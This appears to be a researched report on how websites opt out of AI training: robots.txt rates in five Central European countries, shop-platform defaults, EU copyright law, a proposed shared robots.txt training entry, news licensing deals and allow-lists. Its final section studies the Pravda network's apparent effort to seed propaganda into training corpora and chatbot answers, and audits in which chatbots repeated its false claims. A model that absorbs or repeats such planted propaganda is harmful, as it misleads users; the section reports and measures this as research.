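| Poland | 2.08% | 15–20% | A machine-readable format, with metadata |
| Hungary | about 1.0% | 15–20% | An advance objection in machine-readable form |
| Germany | 0.70% | 15–20% | Machine-readable form |

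(The Hungarian rate follows from the country effects in Lawenda's statistical models.)

Opt-out rates don't follow the legal wording. Slovak law is the least demanding and Czech law is stricter, yet the two webs have similar rates, and the same shop platform serves both. After Lawenda accounted for the platform each site uses, the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and the gap between Slovakia and Germany from 2.36 to 0.38. These models leave out PixelX, a German host that serves an opt-out for every customer without a robots.txt file, so the starting gaps are wider than in the table. Poland's gap barely changed, but Lawenda had built the Polish list from more sources than the others. In the part of that list comparable to the other four, only 1.32% of sites opt out. Five countries are too few to test whether the law has any effect of its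 own.

Individual files supply 58% of the opt-outs in Germany, but this doesn't show that most German owners decide for themselves, because 43% of the individual files across the five webs looked as if software had generated them. If one ignores trivial differences, such as blank lines and the site's own address, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites have an opt-out file unlike any other, so fewer than one owner in 200 wrote their own.

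### Defaults and switches

IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes a setting, and 95.2% of its 2,558 shops carry the block. Squarespace refuses them only if the owner turns on a setting, and 0.19% of its live sites on the five webs use it. Across all the vendors Lawenda examined, settings that were on by default were active on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, while settings that owners had to find were active on at most 2.1%. Artists seem more motivated than most customers, since 17% of the Squarespace artists in the earlier American sample had turned on the same setting.

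Shoptet, the platform behind the Czech and Slovak figures, changed its default in the late summer of 2026. Lawenda looked up 25 of its shops in Common Crawl's archive, and 23 of them had gained the same line in robots.txt between mid-August and mid-September:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Shoptet merchants can separately allow, refuse or leave unset the use of their shop's content for search, AI answers and AI training. In a trial shop opened on November 5, Shoptet had already allowed search, refused training and left AI answers unset. By October, about 60% of Czech Shoptet shops carried a line with these defaults, as did 62% of Slovak and 67% of Hungarian ones. Only about 1% carried a line permitting every use, and the rest had neither line. It's unlikely that more than a third of the shopkeepers had cleared the setting within weeks, so the new default may not have reached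 every shop.

Without this one template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. A survey in July would presumably have found both webs about as open to AI crawlers as Hungary's.

The change may not have taken any Czech text away from AI developers so far. A Content Signal doesn't stop crawlers from fetching a page, and CCBot evidently still visits these shops. Among Czech sites that Common Crawl recorded in all three of its summer crawls, 4.95% opt out, compared with 1.04% of those it recorded once, and Lawenda attributes the difference mainly to platform shops. The text is in the archive, so the signal matters only if a developer reads it and then drops the pages. Even then, the developer would mostly lose product descriptions. The format is also only a proposal, and a draft specification, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), was due to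 expire in April 2026. Shoptet leaves the setting for AI answers blank. Cloudflare says that a missing signal "conveys no meaning", so the shops neither permit nor refuse that use of their pages.

Few Cloudflare customers on these five webs have switched on its managed robots.txt. But since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owner of each new domain whether to block AI crawlers at the network level. Lawenda's survey can't count those blocks, so he has probably underestimated intermediaries' influence on crawler access.

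### A random sample from the Slovak registry

Lists made from Common Crawl miss many of the sites that block CCBot. Slovakia's domain registry publishes the names of all 493,505 .sk domains, so Lawenda could measure the error. He drew 10,000 at random and, among the 7,787 that responded, compared the domains on Common Crawl's list with those missing from it.

| Slovak sites in the random sample | On the list | Not on the list | All |
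|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that answered | 2,010 | 5,777 | 7,787 |
| Opt out and block CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% | 2.1% |
| Opt out without blocking CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% | 2.2% |
| All opt-outs | 2.94% | 4.78% | 4.30% |

The true Slovak rate is therefore about 4.3%, and the list understates it by about a third. Nearly all of the error comes from sites that block CCBot. Other kinds of opt-out are about as common on the list as off it. As Lawenda concedes, the direction of the bias is almost true by definition, but its size is not. The bias probably affects the other four webs too, but nobody can draw the same sample there because their registries don't publish complete lists.

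The random sample also gives a different picture of who opts out. Vendor defaults produced 71% of the Slovak opt-outs on Common Crawl's list but only 30% of those in the random sample, while the share from individual files rose from 22% to 47%. Shoptet's shops stay on the list because their opt-out line lets CCBot in, while sites whose owners block CCBot drop off it. The finding that one setting produces about three quarters of Czech and Slovak opt-outs therefore applies to the sites on Common Crawl's list. On the whole Slovak web, Shoptet's share is at most 30%, and the Czech figure would probably fall as well.

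The bias is most extreme for Cloudflare's managed file, which blocks CCBot. Of the 47 sites in the sample that used the file, 46 were missing from the list. This helps explain why Lawenda's counts for Cloudflare are low, while Liu found that Cloudflare's file accounted for nearly two thirds of the Google-Extended blocks among sites in American search results. It can't explain all of the difference, because the managed file makes up only about 14% of opt-outs even in the Slovak random sample.

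### English and smaller languages

Opt-out rates differ far more between newspapers and ordinary sites than among these countries. Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, according to Lawenda. That is almost 70 times the rate at which ordinary German sites opted out of AI training nearly three years later. The Central European rates are a poor guide to Africa, Asia or Latin America, because shop platforms and hosts tend to serve particular regions. If the most popular shop builder in Indonesia or Kenya doesn't opt sites out by default, that country's rate could be well under 1%, and a software update that added such a default could multiply it.

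How blocking affects the position of English depends on whether one counts shares or amounts of text. A language's share of a corpus grows if its sites withdraw a smaller proportion of their text than other sites do. Suppose that English makes up 50% of a corpus and Czech 1%. If sites withdraw 6% of the English text, close to what Longpre and colleagues found restricted in English corpora in 2024, and 2% of the text in every other language, 96% of the corpus remains. English falls to 49.0% (47 ÷ 96) and Czech rises to 1.02% (0.98 ÷ 96). When the makers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, removed sites that had opted out, they lost a larger share of their English text than of their other text. On this evidence, blocking slightly reduces the dominance of English.

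But the Czech part of the corpus has still shrunk, and a small language has less to spare. Take a newspaper publisher whose archive holds 50 million tokens, or roughly 60,000 articles. If it publishes in English and leaves, a corpus the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, loses 0.0003% of its text. If it publishes in a language with only 2 billion tokens of usable web text, a tenth of them news, the corpus loses 2.5% of everything in that language and a quarter of the news. (The figures for the small language are invented, but a few publishers do dominate the press in many small countries.)

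Other text can make up for some of that loss. A model can learn about photosynthesis or the French Revolution from English text and explain them in Slovak, and the publisher's older articles are still in Common Crawl's archive. But English text can't replace coverage of Slovak courts, town councils and football clubs, or the way Slovak journalists write about them. A reader in Košice could find that a model knows more about Ohio's politics than about Slovakia's, even though blocking had raised the Slovak share of the corpus. Lawenda raises the possibility that platform defaults reduce the text available for smaller languages, but his data don't measure it.

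### Whose choice counts under European law

In the European Union these signals have a legal basis. Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner". For work on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges companies that provide general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them. A voluntary Code of Practice details how to do so, and most of the largest American and European model developers have signed it. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that signatories commit to following the machine-readable preferences that sites express.

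Nobody has settled what an appropriate reservation looks like. The European Commission ran a consultation on acceptable protocols from December 2025 to January 2026, but it had published no list by October. National courts had meanwhile given different answers, as Lawenda recounts:

- In October 2024, a court in Amsterdam held that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough, in a case about a news monitoring service.
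- That December, the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection, in a case about a search engine.
- In Hamburg, where a photographer sued LAION, an organisation that compiles image collections for AI, the first court suggested in passing that a refusal in ordinary prose might count as machine-readable. The appeal court called the point disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 3, 2026, and had not ruled by October.

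A Hungarian court has also asked the EU's Court of Justice whether training a language model involves copying and whether Article 4 applies to such training. The case was still pending in October.

The directive doesn't address delegated consent. The reservation has to come from the rightholder, and a Shoptet merchant may never have opened the settings page. The argument for counting the default as the merchant's reservation is that the merchant chose the platform, has a contract with it and can change the setting. The Hamburg appeal court reasoned similarly when it attributed an image agency's reservation to the photographer, because the agency was acting as a licensee under a contract. But a photographer who signs with an agency expects it to manage the rights, whereas a merchant is only renting software. The merchant may not even own the rights, since manufacturers often supply the photographs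 and descriptions of what a shop sells.

Lawenda treats whether defaults count as an open legal question. If courts decided they don't, 15% to 78% of the opt-outs on his lists would lose their force. Earlier signals had the same problem. The effect of Do Not Track, a browser setting for refusing online tracking, depended largely on whether the companies that received the signal accepted it as the user's own choice. An AI developer that wanted the text would have a reason to reject a preselected refusal.

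The absence of an opt-out is no better a record of what owners want. Nearly all the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed wanted to keep AI crawlers away, but hardly any had managed to. Any default, whether it blocks or allows crawlers, records a choice for many people who never thought about AI. Cloudflare avoids this problem by requiring new customers to choose, but that doesn't help with the many sites whose owners signed up before it introduced the question.

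### One robots.txt entry for four companies

On October 30, 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a proposal to the IETF for a single entry that would refuse AI training by every company that honours it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support the same day. The proposal, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the ordinary format of robots.txt but puts the name of a purpose where a crawler's name would normally go. Rijo reproduces the draft's example:

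```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site with these lines refuses training on everything except its press kit, where it states a preference for training. The IETF's AI Preferences working group was already developing its own way to attach such preferences to web pages, described in Illyes and Thomson's *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (2025). Kelley borrows the group's definition of AI training, but many crawlers already in use can read his version without new software. Google's robots.txt reader, for instance, discards any line it doesn't recognise, as Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*.

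Under the new scheme, according to Sasson, a rule addressed to all crawlers through the asterisk never counts as a training preference, and a site whose robots.txt file lacks the new entry has stated no preference. No file published before the proposal contained the entry, so every site starts with no stated preference. That includes the Shoptet shops, whose `ai-train=no` has no effect under this scheme unless Shoptet adds the new lines. Rules that name GPTBot or another crawler continue to work as before.

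The companies did not agree on a starting date, or on what else the entry would do.

| Company | When it will honour the entry | Effect on AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From February 1, 2027 | None; a separate setting covers them and allows them by default |
| Google | Early 2027 | Keeps the site's pages out of answers in the Gemini app, unless the site explicitly allows Google-Extended |
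| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | None announced |
| Anthropic | Has begun building support; no date | None announced |

Google's row reflects its decision to treat the entry as a block on Google-Extended, which covers both training and "grounding", giving a model web pages to consult while it answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Some sites now limit Microsoft's use of their pages with tags called NoArchive and NoCache, which will stop working for this purpose on March 1, 2027. Sasson warns that once Microsoft finds either of its new preferences anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on all the site's other pages. Owners who still rely on the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference from December 15, 2026, but it expires in September 2027, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search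 Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026).

The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, which lets anyone submit a draft and receives over 1,000 a year. Cooper thinks this may hardly matter, because if the four largest search and AI companies read the entry, site owners will write it and it will become the standard in practice. She is more critical of the proposal's lack of an equally simple way to allow search but refuse training. Google and Microsoft, which run nearly all of web search, could have backed one. According to Abu-Fadel, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on standards, objects that the companies committed to the draft before the IETF had reviewed it, and that it treats training as permitted until a site refuses. Meta has not committed to the draft.

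Newspapers will probably use the entry first, since they already watch their robots.txt files, and this could initially widen the gap between them and everyone else. The entry should also cover owners whose refusals are incomplete. In Lawenda's survey, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers, depending on the country, had named only a single company's. A refusal of AI training in general would also answer the Amsterdam court's objection to files that exclude only certain crawlers.

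The larger change could come from platforms. A vendor that wants to refuse training for its customers must now maintain a list of crawlers or use a format that few developers have promised to read. With the new entry, it could add two lines once. Lawenda found 45,837 opt-outs across all five national lists, so a platform with that many open sites on the lists could double the total by changing one default. Most of the new refusals would come from the small firms and shops that now rarely refuse. Shop platforms might hesitate, because the same lines would reduce their customers' visibility in Google's Gemini.

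The entry could return some text to open corpora, because it governs how developers use a page but still lets crawlers fetch it. If a newspaper replaced its list of blocked crawlers with the new entry, it would let CCBot in again. Its articles would return to Common Crawl's archive, and from there to FineWeb or its successors, unless the people who build those corpora checked each site's robots.txt and removed the articles.

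## Licensing deals and allow-lists

A publisher that refuses AI crawlers can still sell its articles to the companies that run them, as *The Wall Street Journal* does. Its owner, Dow Jones, has refused all bots by default since May 2026, but Deck reports that the *Journal* makes exceptions for more than 60, including search engine crawlers and three OpenAI bots. Dow Jones belongs to News Corp, whose 2024 deal with OpenAI is worth more than $250 million. The articles therefore remain available to OpenAI, while most other AI companies would have to negotiate for them.

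### How an allow-list works

A robots.txt file that refuses every crawler except those it names is called an allow-list. A very short one might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: GPTBot
Allow: /
```

If a site's allow-list names only Googlebot and GPTBot, every other crawler should stay out, including future ones, so the owner doesn't have to keep adding new names. People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, enforces its allow-list at the server. When it switched from a blocklist, the number of bot names it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to over 30,000, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*.

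Reuters and Time also adopted allow-lists in May 2026. Reuters approves a bot if its operator pays for content, or if the bot sends readers, keeps the site running or helps it earn money, according to Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*. Reuters' robots.txt file allows crawlers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI, and bars the rest from most of the site. Common Crawl isn't on the list, so corpora built from it, like FineWeb, will get new Reuters stories mainly from newspapers that republish them. The Atlantic allows a bot only if its operator has a licensing deal or the bot sends the site a lot of readers.

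Only about 2% of the leading publishers in Deck's article use allow-lists so far. Executives hope the lists will push AI companies to pay. The best-known cases are weak evidence that this works, because Dow Jones, Reuters, Time, The Atlantic and People Inc. (or their parent companies) all had AI deals before they adopted allow-lists.

### Rights to train and rights to display

A licence to train lets a company use articles to adjust a model's parameters. A licence to display lets a chatbot look up an article when a user asks a question and summarise or quote it, usually with a link, but does not affect what the model itself learns. Contracts can grant either right or both, and can limit them to certain titles, years, products or countries, according to *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, an analysis by FT Strategies, the *Financial Times*'s consultancy.

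FT Strategies compared public deals with the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers in July 2026 and found that the two often don't match. *The Wall Street Journal* and *Time*, which have deals with OpenAI, allowed its crawlers. But *USA Today* blocked Meta's crawlers despite a deal with Meta, and *El País* blocked Perplexity's despite its owner's partnership with Perplexity. A licensed company can receive articles through a private feed, so it may not need to crawl the site. Surveys of robots.txt therefore overstate what a paying company loses. They are a better guide to what Common Crawl loses, since it has no such feeds.

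### The main news deals

The table draws mainly on Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026), which records what the parties announced. The political leanings are rough labels based on each outlet's reputation in its home country, not on MBFC's ratings.

| AI company | Publisher and year | Country | Leaning | Announced use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Associated Press, 2023 | US | Non-partisan agency | Training, on the archive since 1985 |
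| OpenAI | Axel Springer, 2023 | Germany, US | Mostly centre-right | Training and answers |
| OpenAI | *Le Monde*, 2024 | France | Centre-left | Training and answers |
| OpenAI | Prisa (*El País*), 2024 | Spain | Centre-left | Training and answers |
| OpenAI | News Corp, 2024 | US, UK, Australia | Right | Use in OpenAI's language models |
| OpenAI | *The Guardian*, 2025 | UK | Left | Answers |
| OpenAI | *Washington Post*, 2025 | US | Centre-left | Answers |
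| OpenAI | Groupe Figaro, 2026 | France | Right | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | *New York Times*, 2025 | US | Centre-left | Training and answers |
| Amazon | Reach, 2026 | UK | Left and right titles | Use in Amazon's Nova model, and answers |
| Meta | Fox News, Daily Caller, *Washington Examiner*, 2025 | US | Right | Answers |
| Meta | CNN, 2025 | US | Centre-left | Answers |
| Meta | News Corp, 2026 | US, UK | Right | Archive and new articles in Meta's AI tools |
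| Google | Associated Press, 2025 | US | Non-partisan agency | Answers |
| Mistral | Agence France-Presse, 2025 | France | News agency | Answers |
| Apple | BBC, *The Guardian*, Newsmax and others, 2026 | UK, US and others | Mixed | Answers |

"Answers" means the announcement mentions only answers, though the contract may allow other uses. *Le Monde*'s deal with Perplexity is unusual in that the newspaper expressly ruled out training.

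The scope of Meta's deals with conservative outlets is unclear. Meta announced them as a way to bring more real-time content to its assistant. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, describes the same deals as incorporating the publishers' content into Llama, Meta's language model. That could mean training Llama on the articles, or only letting an assistant built on Llama look them up. An executive at People Inc., which signed at the same time, called its agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", which could also describe either arrangement.

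On November 30, 2026, Apple announced partnerships that put news into answers from its assistant, Siri. Voorhees, in *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News*, lists the BBC, *The Guardian* and the conservative channel Newsmax among the partners. Apple had earlier signed deals that included training rights, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting that MacRumors (2026) summarises.

Anthropic had no known news licence until November 2026, when *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) described a deal with the Associated Press. Neither company has confirmed the deal, which reportedly covers live election results, and these wouldn't help to train a model.

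### Different selections of the press

On the announced terms, no publisher in the table has licensed its work for training to both OpenAI and Amazon. The *New York Times*, which leans left, is suing OpenAI and has sold training rights to Amazon. It is the best-known English-language paper licensed for Amazon's models. News Corp, the largest English-language newspaper group licensed for OpenAI's models, leans right and has no deal with Amazon in the table.

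This difference is in new, licensed text, and it may be small compared with the rest of the training data. OpenAI's older training data probably includes many *New York Times* articles, which are the subject of the lawsuit. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the licensed text they train on.

A media specialist told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appeared to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. If so, one newspaper's view of politics would represent a whole national press. In France, OpenAI had a deal only with *Le Monde* until November 2026, when it added Groupe Figaro and the media division of the luxury group LVMH. It has had two deals in India since September. The table still lists only one publisher in Spain, the owner of the centre-left *El País*.

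Publishers also block some unlicensed companies more often than others. On 100 newspaper sites that Zyte checked in 2026, 51% had rules against OpenAI's GPTBot and 51% against CCBot, compared with 33% against Applebot-Extended, Apple's training setting, and 25% against Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's training crawler. Some of these rules may cover only part of a site. Meta can therefore crawl some newspapers that block OpenAI, without paying for a licence. Many of these gaps may be accidental, since GPTBot was one of the first names publishers learned to block.

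As with academic journals, developers that can't afford licences are left with whatever sites still let their crawlers in.

### Who gets paid

Most of the money that reporters have been able to trace goes to one owner. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker on a public relations site, lists these annual figures for news publishers:

| Publisher | Buyer | Reported payment a year |
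|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | About $50 million |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million |
| *New York Times* | Amazon | $20–25 million |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | About $13 million |
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI | $5–10 million |
| *Times of India* publisher | OpenAI | About $5 million |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | About $3 million |

(The first figure spreads $250 million over five years.) News Corp's two deals make up about two thirds of the total, though the true share could be quite different because only about one in five deals on the tracker has a reported value. News Corp, a right-leaning owner, is far ahead by reported money. This complicates the Media Research Center's complaint, which is based on a count of outlets, that AI companies' training agreements favour left-leaning ones.

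Local papers get some money if they belong to a chain. USA Today's owner included more than 200 local titles in its deal with Perplexity, and Lee Enterprises, which also owns local papers, joined Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme. Independent local publishers get fewer offers. Village Media, a Canadian company that runs local news sites, received funding, software credits and technical support from OpenAI, but the tracker gives no cash figure.

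Collective schemes are the main alternative. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade body with about 2,200 member publishers, agreed terms in March 2026 under which members can license their articles to Bria, an AI company, and keep half the revenue. Google expanded its paid news pilot to more than 400 publications in October. These schemes give some small outlets an option besides blocking crawlers or giving their work away, though nobody has published what a typical small member earns.

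Almost no publicly reported AI deals involve outlets for ethnic or religious minorities. One exception is Blavity, a media company for Black Americans, which joined Perplexity's revenue-sharing programme in 2024. Small outlets may have signed unreported deals, but a paper with a few thousand readers has little to bargain with. It can use an allow-list like Reuters's, but Search Engine Journal points out that this doesn't guarantee that anyone will negotiate.

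Blocking crawlers also takes work. Bay City News, a local newsroom in California, had to look for another way to stop AI bots after finding that they ignored its robots.txt file (Nakashima, 2026, *AI bots ignored our "do not enter" sign*). Denmark's publishers, who negotiate as a group, sued OpenAI in February 2026 after failing to reach a deal. In June 2026, more than 30 local American publishers, with about 400 titles between them, sued OpenAI and Microsoft.

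### Refusing training while staying in AI search

Many publishers that refuse training still want AI search engines to find them. In the FT Strategies sample, 39 of the 70 publishers fully blocked GPTBot, but only 16 fully blocked OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Software start-ups make the same distinction, although few block anything. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 of 569 start-up sites blocked a training crawler and only three blocked an AI search crawler.

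Google gave researchers a better test in 2026, when it began letting sites leave AI Overviews without affecting their ordinary search ranking. AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary results and list their sources. Blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a site from them, and until 2026 a site could leave only by giving up search traffic, so publishers complained that they had no real choice. Google added the new setting after an order from Britain's competition authority and opened it to everyone on August 31.

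Liu examined whether the roughly 22,000 sites in his sample that blocked AI crawlers would now leave the overviews. Only a site's owner can see whether the setting is on, so he looked for sites that kept their place in the ordinary results but disappeared from the overviews' sources. The site of Zyppy, a search marketing firm, followed this pattern, and it is the only site whose owner has publicly reported using the setting.

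Hardly any other site followed. In the first week, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of the 14,871 blocking sites with enough citations to check. Liu then compared the same sites on the same searches before and after August 31, using sites that block no AI crawler as a control group. Google cited the typical site that blocks Google-Extended 1.1 percentage points more often, up from about 43%, though part of that rise may have begun before the setting opened. If many blockers had left, Google would have cited them less often relative to the control group.

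The figure became a fall of 2.6 points when Liu gave every search result equal weight, which lets the biggest sites dominate. Amazon, Reddit and PubMed Central accounted for most of the fall. Google still cited all three, and similar sites that don't block Google-Extended also lost citations, so a change in how Google picks its sources is a more likely cause than sites leaving.

Many of these sites use Cloudflare's ready-made file and may never have made a decision about AI. But Liu found no detectable withdrawal among the 3,014 publishers and news sites that had written the block themselves. Even Penske Media and Chegg stayed in AI Overviews after suing Google over them.

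Publishers that stay may still dislike the arrangement. Liu cites two experiments in which AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appeared. A site that leaves doesn't get those clicks back, because the overview still appears, with a competitor's link instead. Publishers might do better if they all left together, but each one loses by leaving alone. Some may also be waiting to see what others do. Google also reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an answer.

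Liu's data cover only eleven weeks, and the setting lets an owner exclude a domain, a subdomain or a directory, but not a single article. The British order requires Google to offer control over individual pages by March 2027. How publishers use that control will show whether they want to keep their most valuable reporting out of AI answers while leaving the rest in.

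## The Pravda network and publishers who want to be scraped

Crawlers that copy articles for free hurt newspapers that depend on subscriptions, but a publisher that mainly wants to spread a message gains from every copy, so it has no reason to block crawlers. The best-documented example of such a publisher is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages.

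### Who runs it and how much it publishes

The first public account of the network was *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation. It describes at least 193 sites that carried no original writing, only material relayed from pro-Russian sources. The sites first carried local news from Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine, they turned to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that supported Ukraine.

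VIGINUM attributed the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank Atlantic Council, worked with the Finnish company CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) also links the sites to TigerWeb through forensic analysis. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, Shevchenko, in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

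The usual figure for the network's output is 3.6 million articles a year. InfoRadar (2025), a site run by Romania's defence ministry, traces it to the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that measured more than 20,000 articles every 48 hours. That rate gives 3.65 million a year, so the figure is probably a projection, although others cite it as a count for 2024. Aksyonova reports that CheckFirst and DFRLab put the total published so far at more than 3.7 million items. Most are reposts from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Of the 150 sites that the ratings company NewsGuard identified, about 40 are in Russian and carry the names of Ukrainian regions, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The others publish in languages from across Europe, Africa and Asia.

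Researchers infer that the sites target machines mainly from how badly they serve people. Resilience Media describes them as clunky, mistranslated and hard to navigate. SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, also quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but it doesn't show that TigerWeb built the sites for that purpose.

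Other motives could also explain these websites. Reposting gets material from sanctioned Russian outlets past European restrictions, and publishing so many pages may raise the sites in ordinary search results. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. An enormous article count would help them do that even if no AI system used the articles.

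### Text absorbed in training

A false story can get into a chatbot's answer because the developer trained the model on it, or because the chatbot found it through live search when the user asked. A developer can quickly keep a site out of search results by blocking it, but text the model was trained on is much harder to remove.

The Pravda network's text is available for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 pages from its main English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site offers crawlers a sitemap, a list of links to its pages, which makes the pages easy to copy. But 40,000 pages is only about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion items in a single Common Crawl release.

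DFRLab tested whether such text ends up in a model by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The test involves no live search, so it can detect only what the model learned in training. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab tested older propaganda.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result |
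|---|---|---|
| A 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies | The model reproduced it almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of it |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because CCBot doesn't run the scripts that load the text | No sign of the articles |
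| Press releases circulated by the same PR firms | Readable text | The model reproduced some, including companies' phone numbers |

A large presence in Common Crawl is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to memorise something. Filtering and deduplication may explain why the 10,000 pages left no trace, and the RT article may have been memorised because other websites quoted it. The phone numbers also show that propagandists aren't the only publishers who gain from being copied. A company that pays to distribute a press release wants it to reach as many people and machines as possible.

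Chinese state propaganda is far more common than Pravda's in at least one open corpus. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so excluding those sites would still leave most of the text.

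Excluding sites is nevertheless the simplest defence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for 34 European languages whose developers excluded the Pravda network from its training data. They also removed Russian-language text on some topics where Russian law suppresses dissent. They haven't tested how much this changed the model's answers. Pravda text can also enter training data through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, mostly in Russian and Ukrainian.

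### Conflicting audits of chatbots

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and were inconclusive in 18.2%. In a separate test that April, Alyukov and colleagues found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

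Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and collected 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three were about well-known topics, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about obscure stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

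Of the 416 answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. None of the answers about well-known claims linked to a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, a gap that researchers call a data void. On this view, the citations result from a lack of other sources, not from the network's influence on the chatbots' training.

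Copilot made 28 of the 34 citations of Pravda, while Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited Pravda. Most of the false answers therefore can't be traced to a Pravda page. They could have come from other websites or training data, or the model could have made them up.

Deliberate flooding can also take advantage of gaps in coverage. A propagandist can create such a gap by inventing an event, because no reliable outlet will have covered it until someone publishes a fact-check. Alyukov and colleagues consider whether the network targets such gaps but think it unlikely, because its sites repost pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

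They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers against the chatbots even though they flagged a claim as false. The last criticism is hard to judge without the scoring rules, since NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking. The choice of questions and chatbots probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard's ten chatbots included Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which did worst in a later NewsGuard audit. Companies may also have corrected some answers in the six weeks between NewsGuard's report and the second test.

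The later audits cover false claims from more sources, so they can't show whether the Pravda network itself has become more or less effective.

| Audit | Claims tested | Chatbots | Answers that failed | Route it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Spread by the Pravda network | 10 | 33.5% | Either, without telling them apart |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Kremlin claims, in 13 questions | 4 | 5% | Live search, where the answer cites a page |
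| NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 | 35% | Either, without telling them apart |
| NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | 11 | Over 28% | Either, without telling them apart |
| NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), July 2026 | 15 claims from Russia, China and Iran | 6 | About 25%, including muddled answers | Mostly live search |

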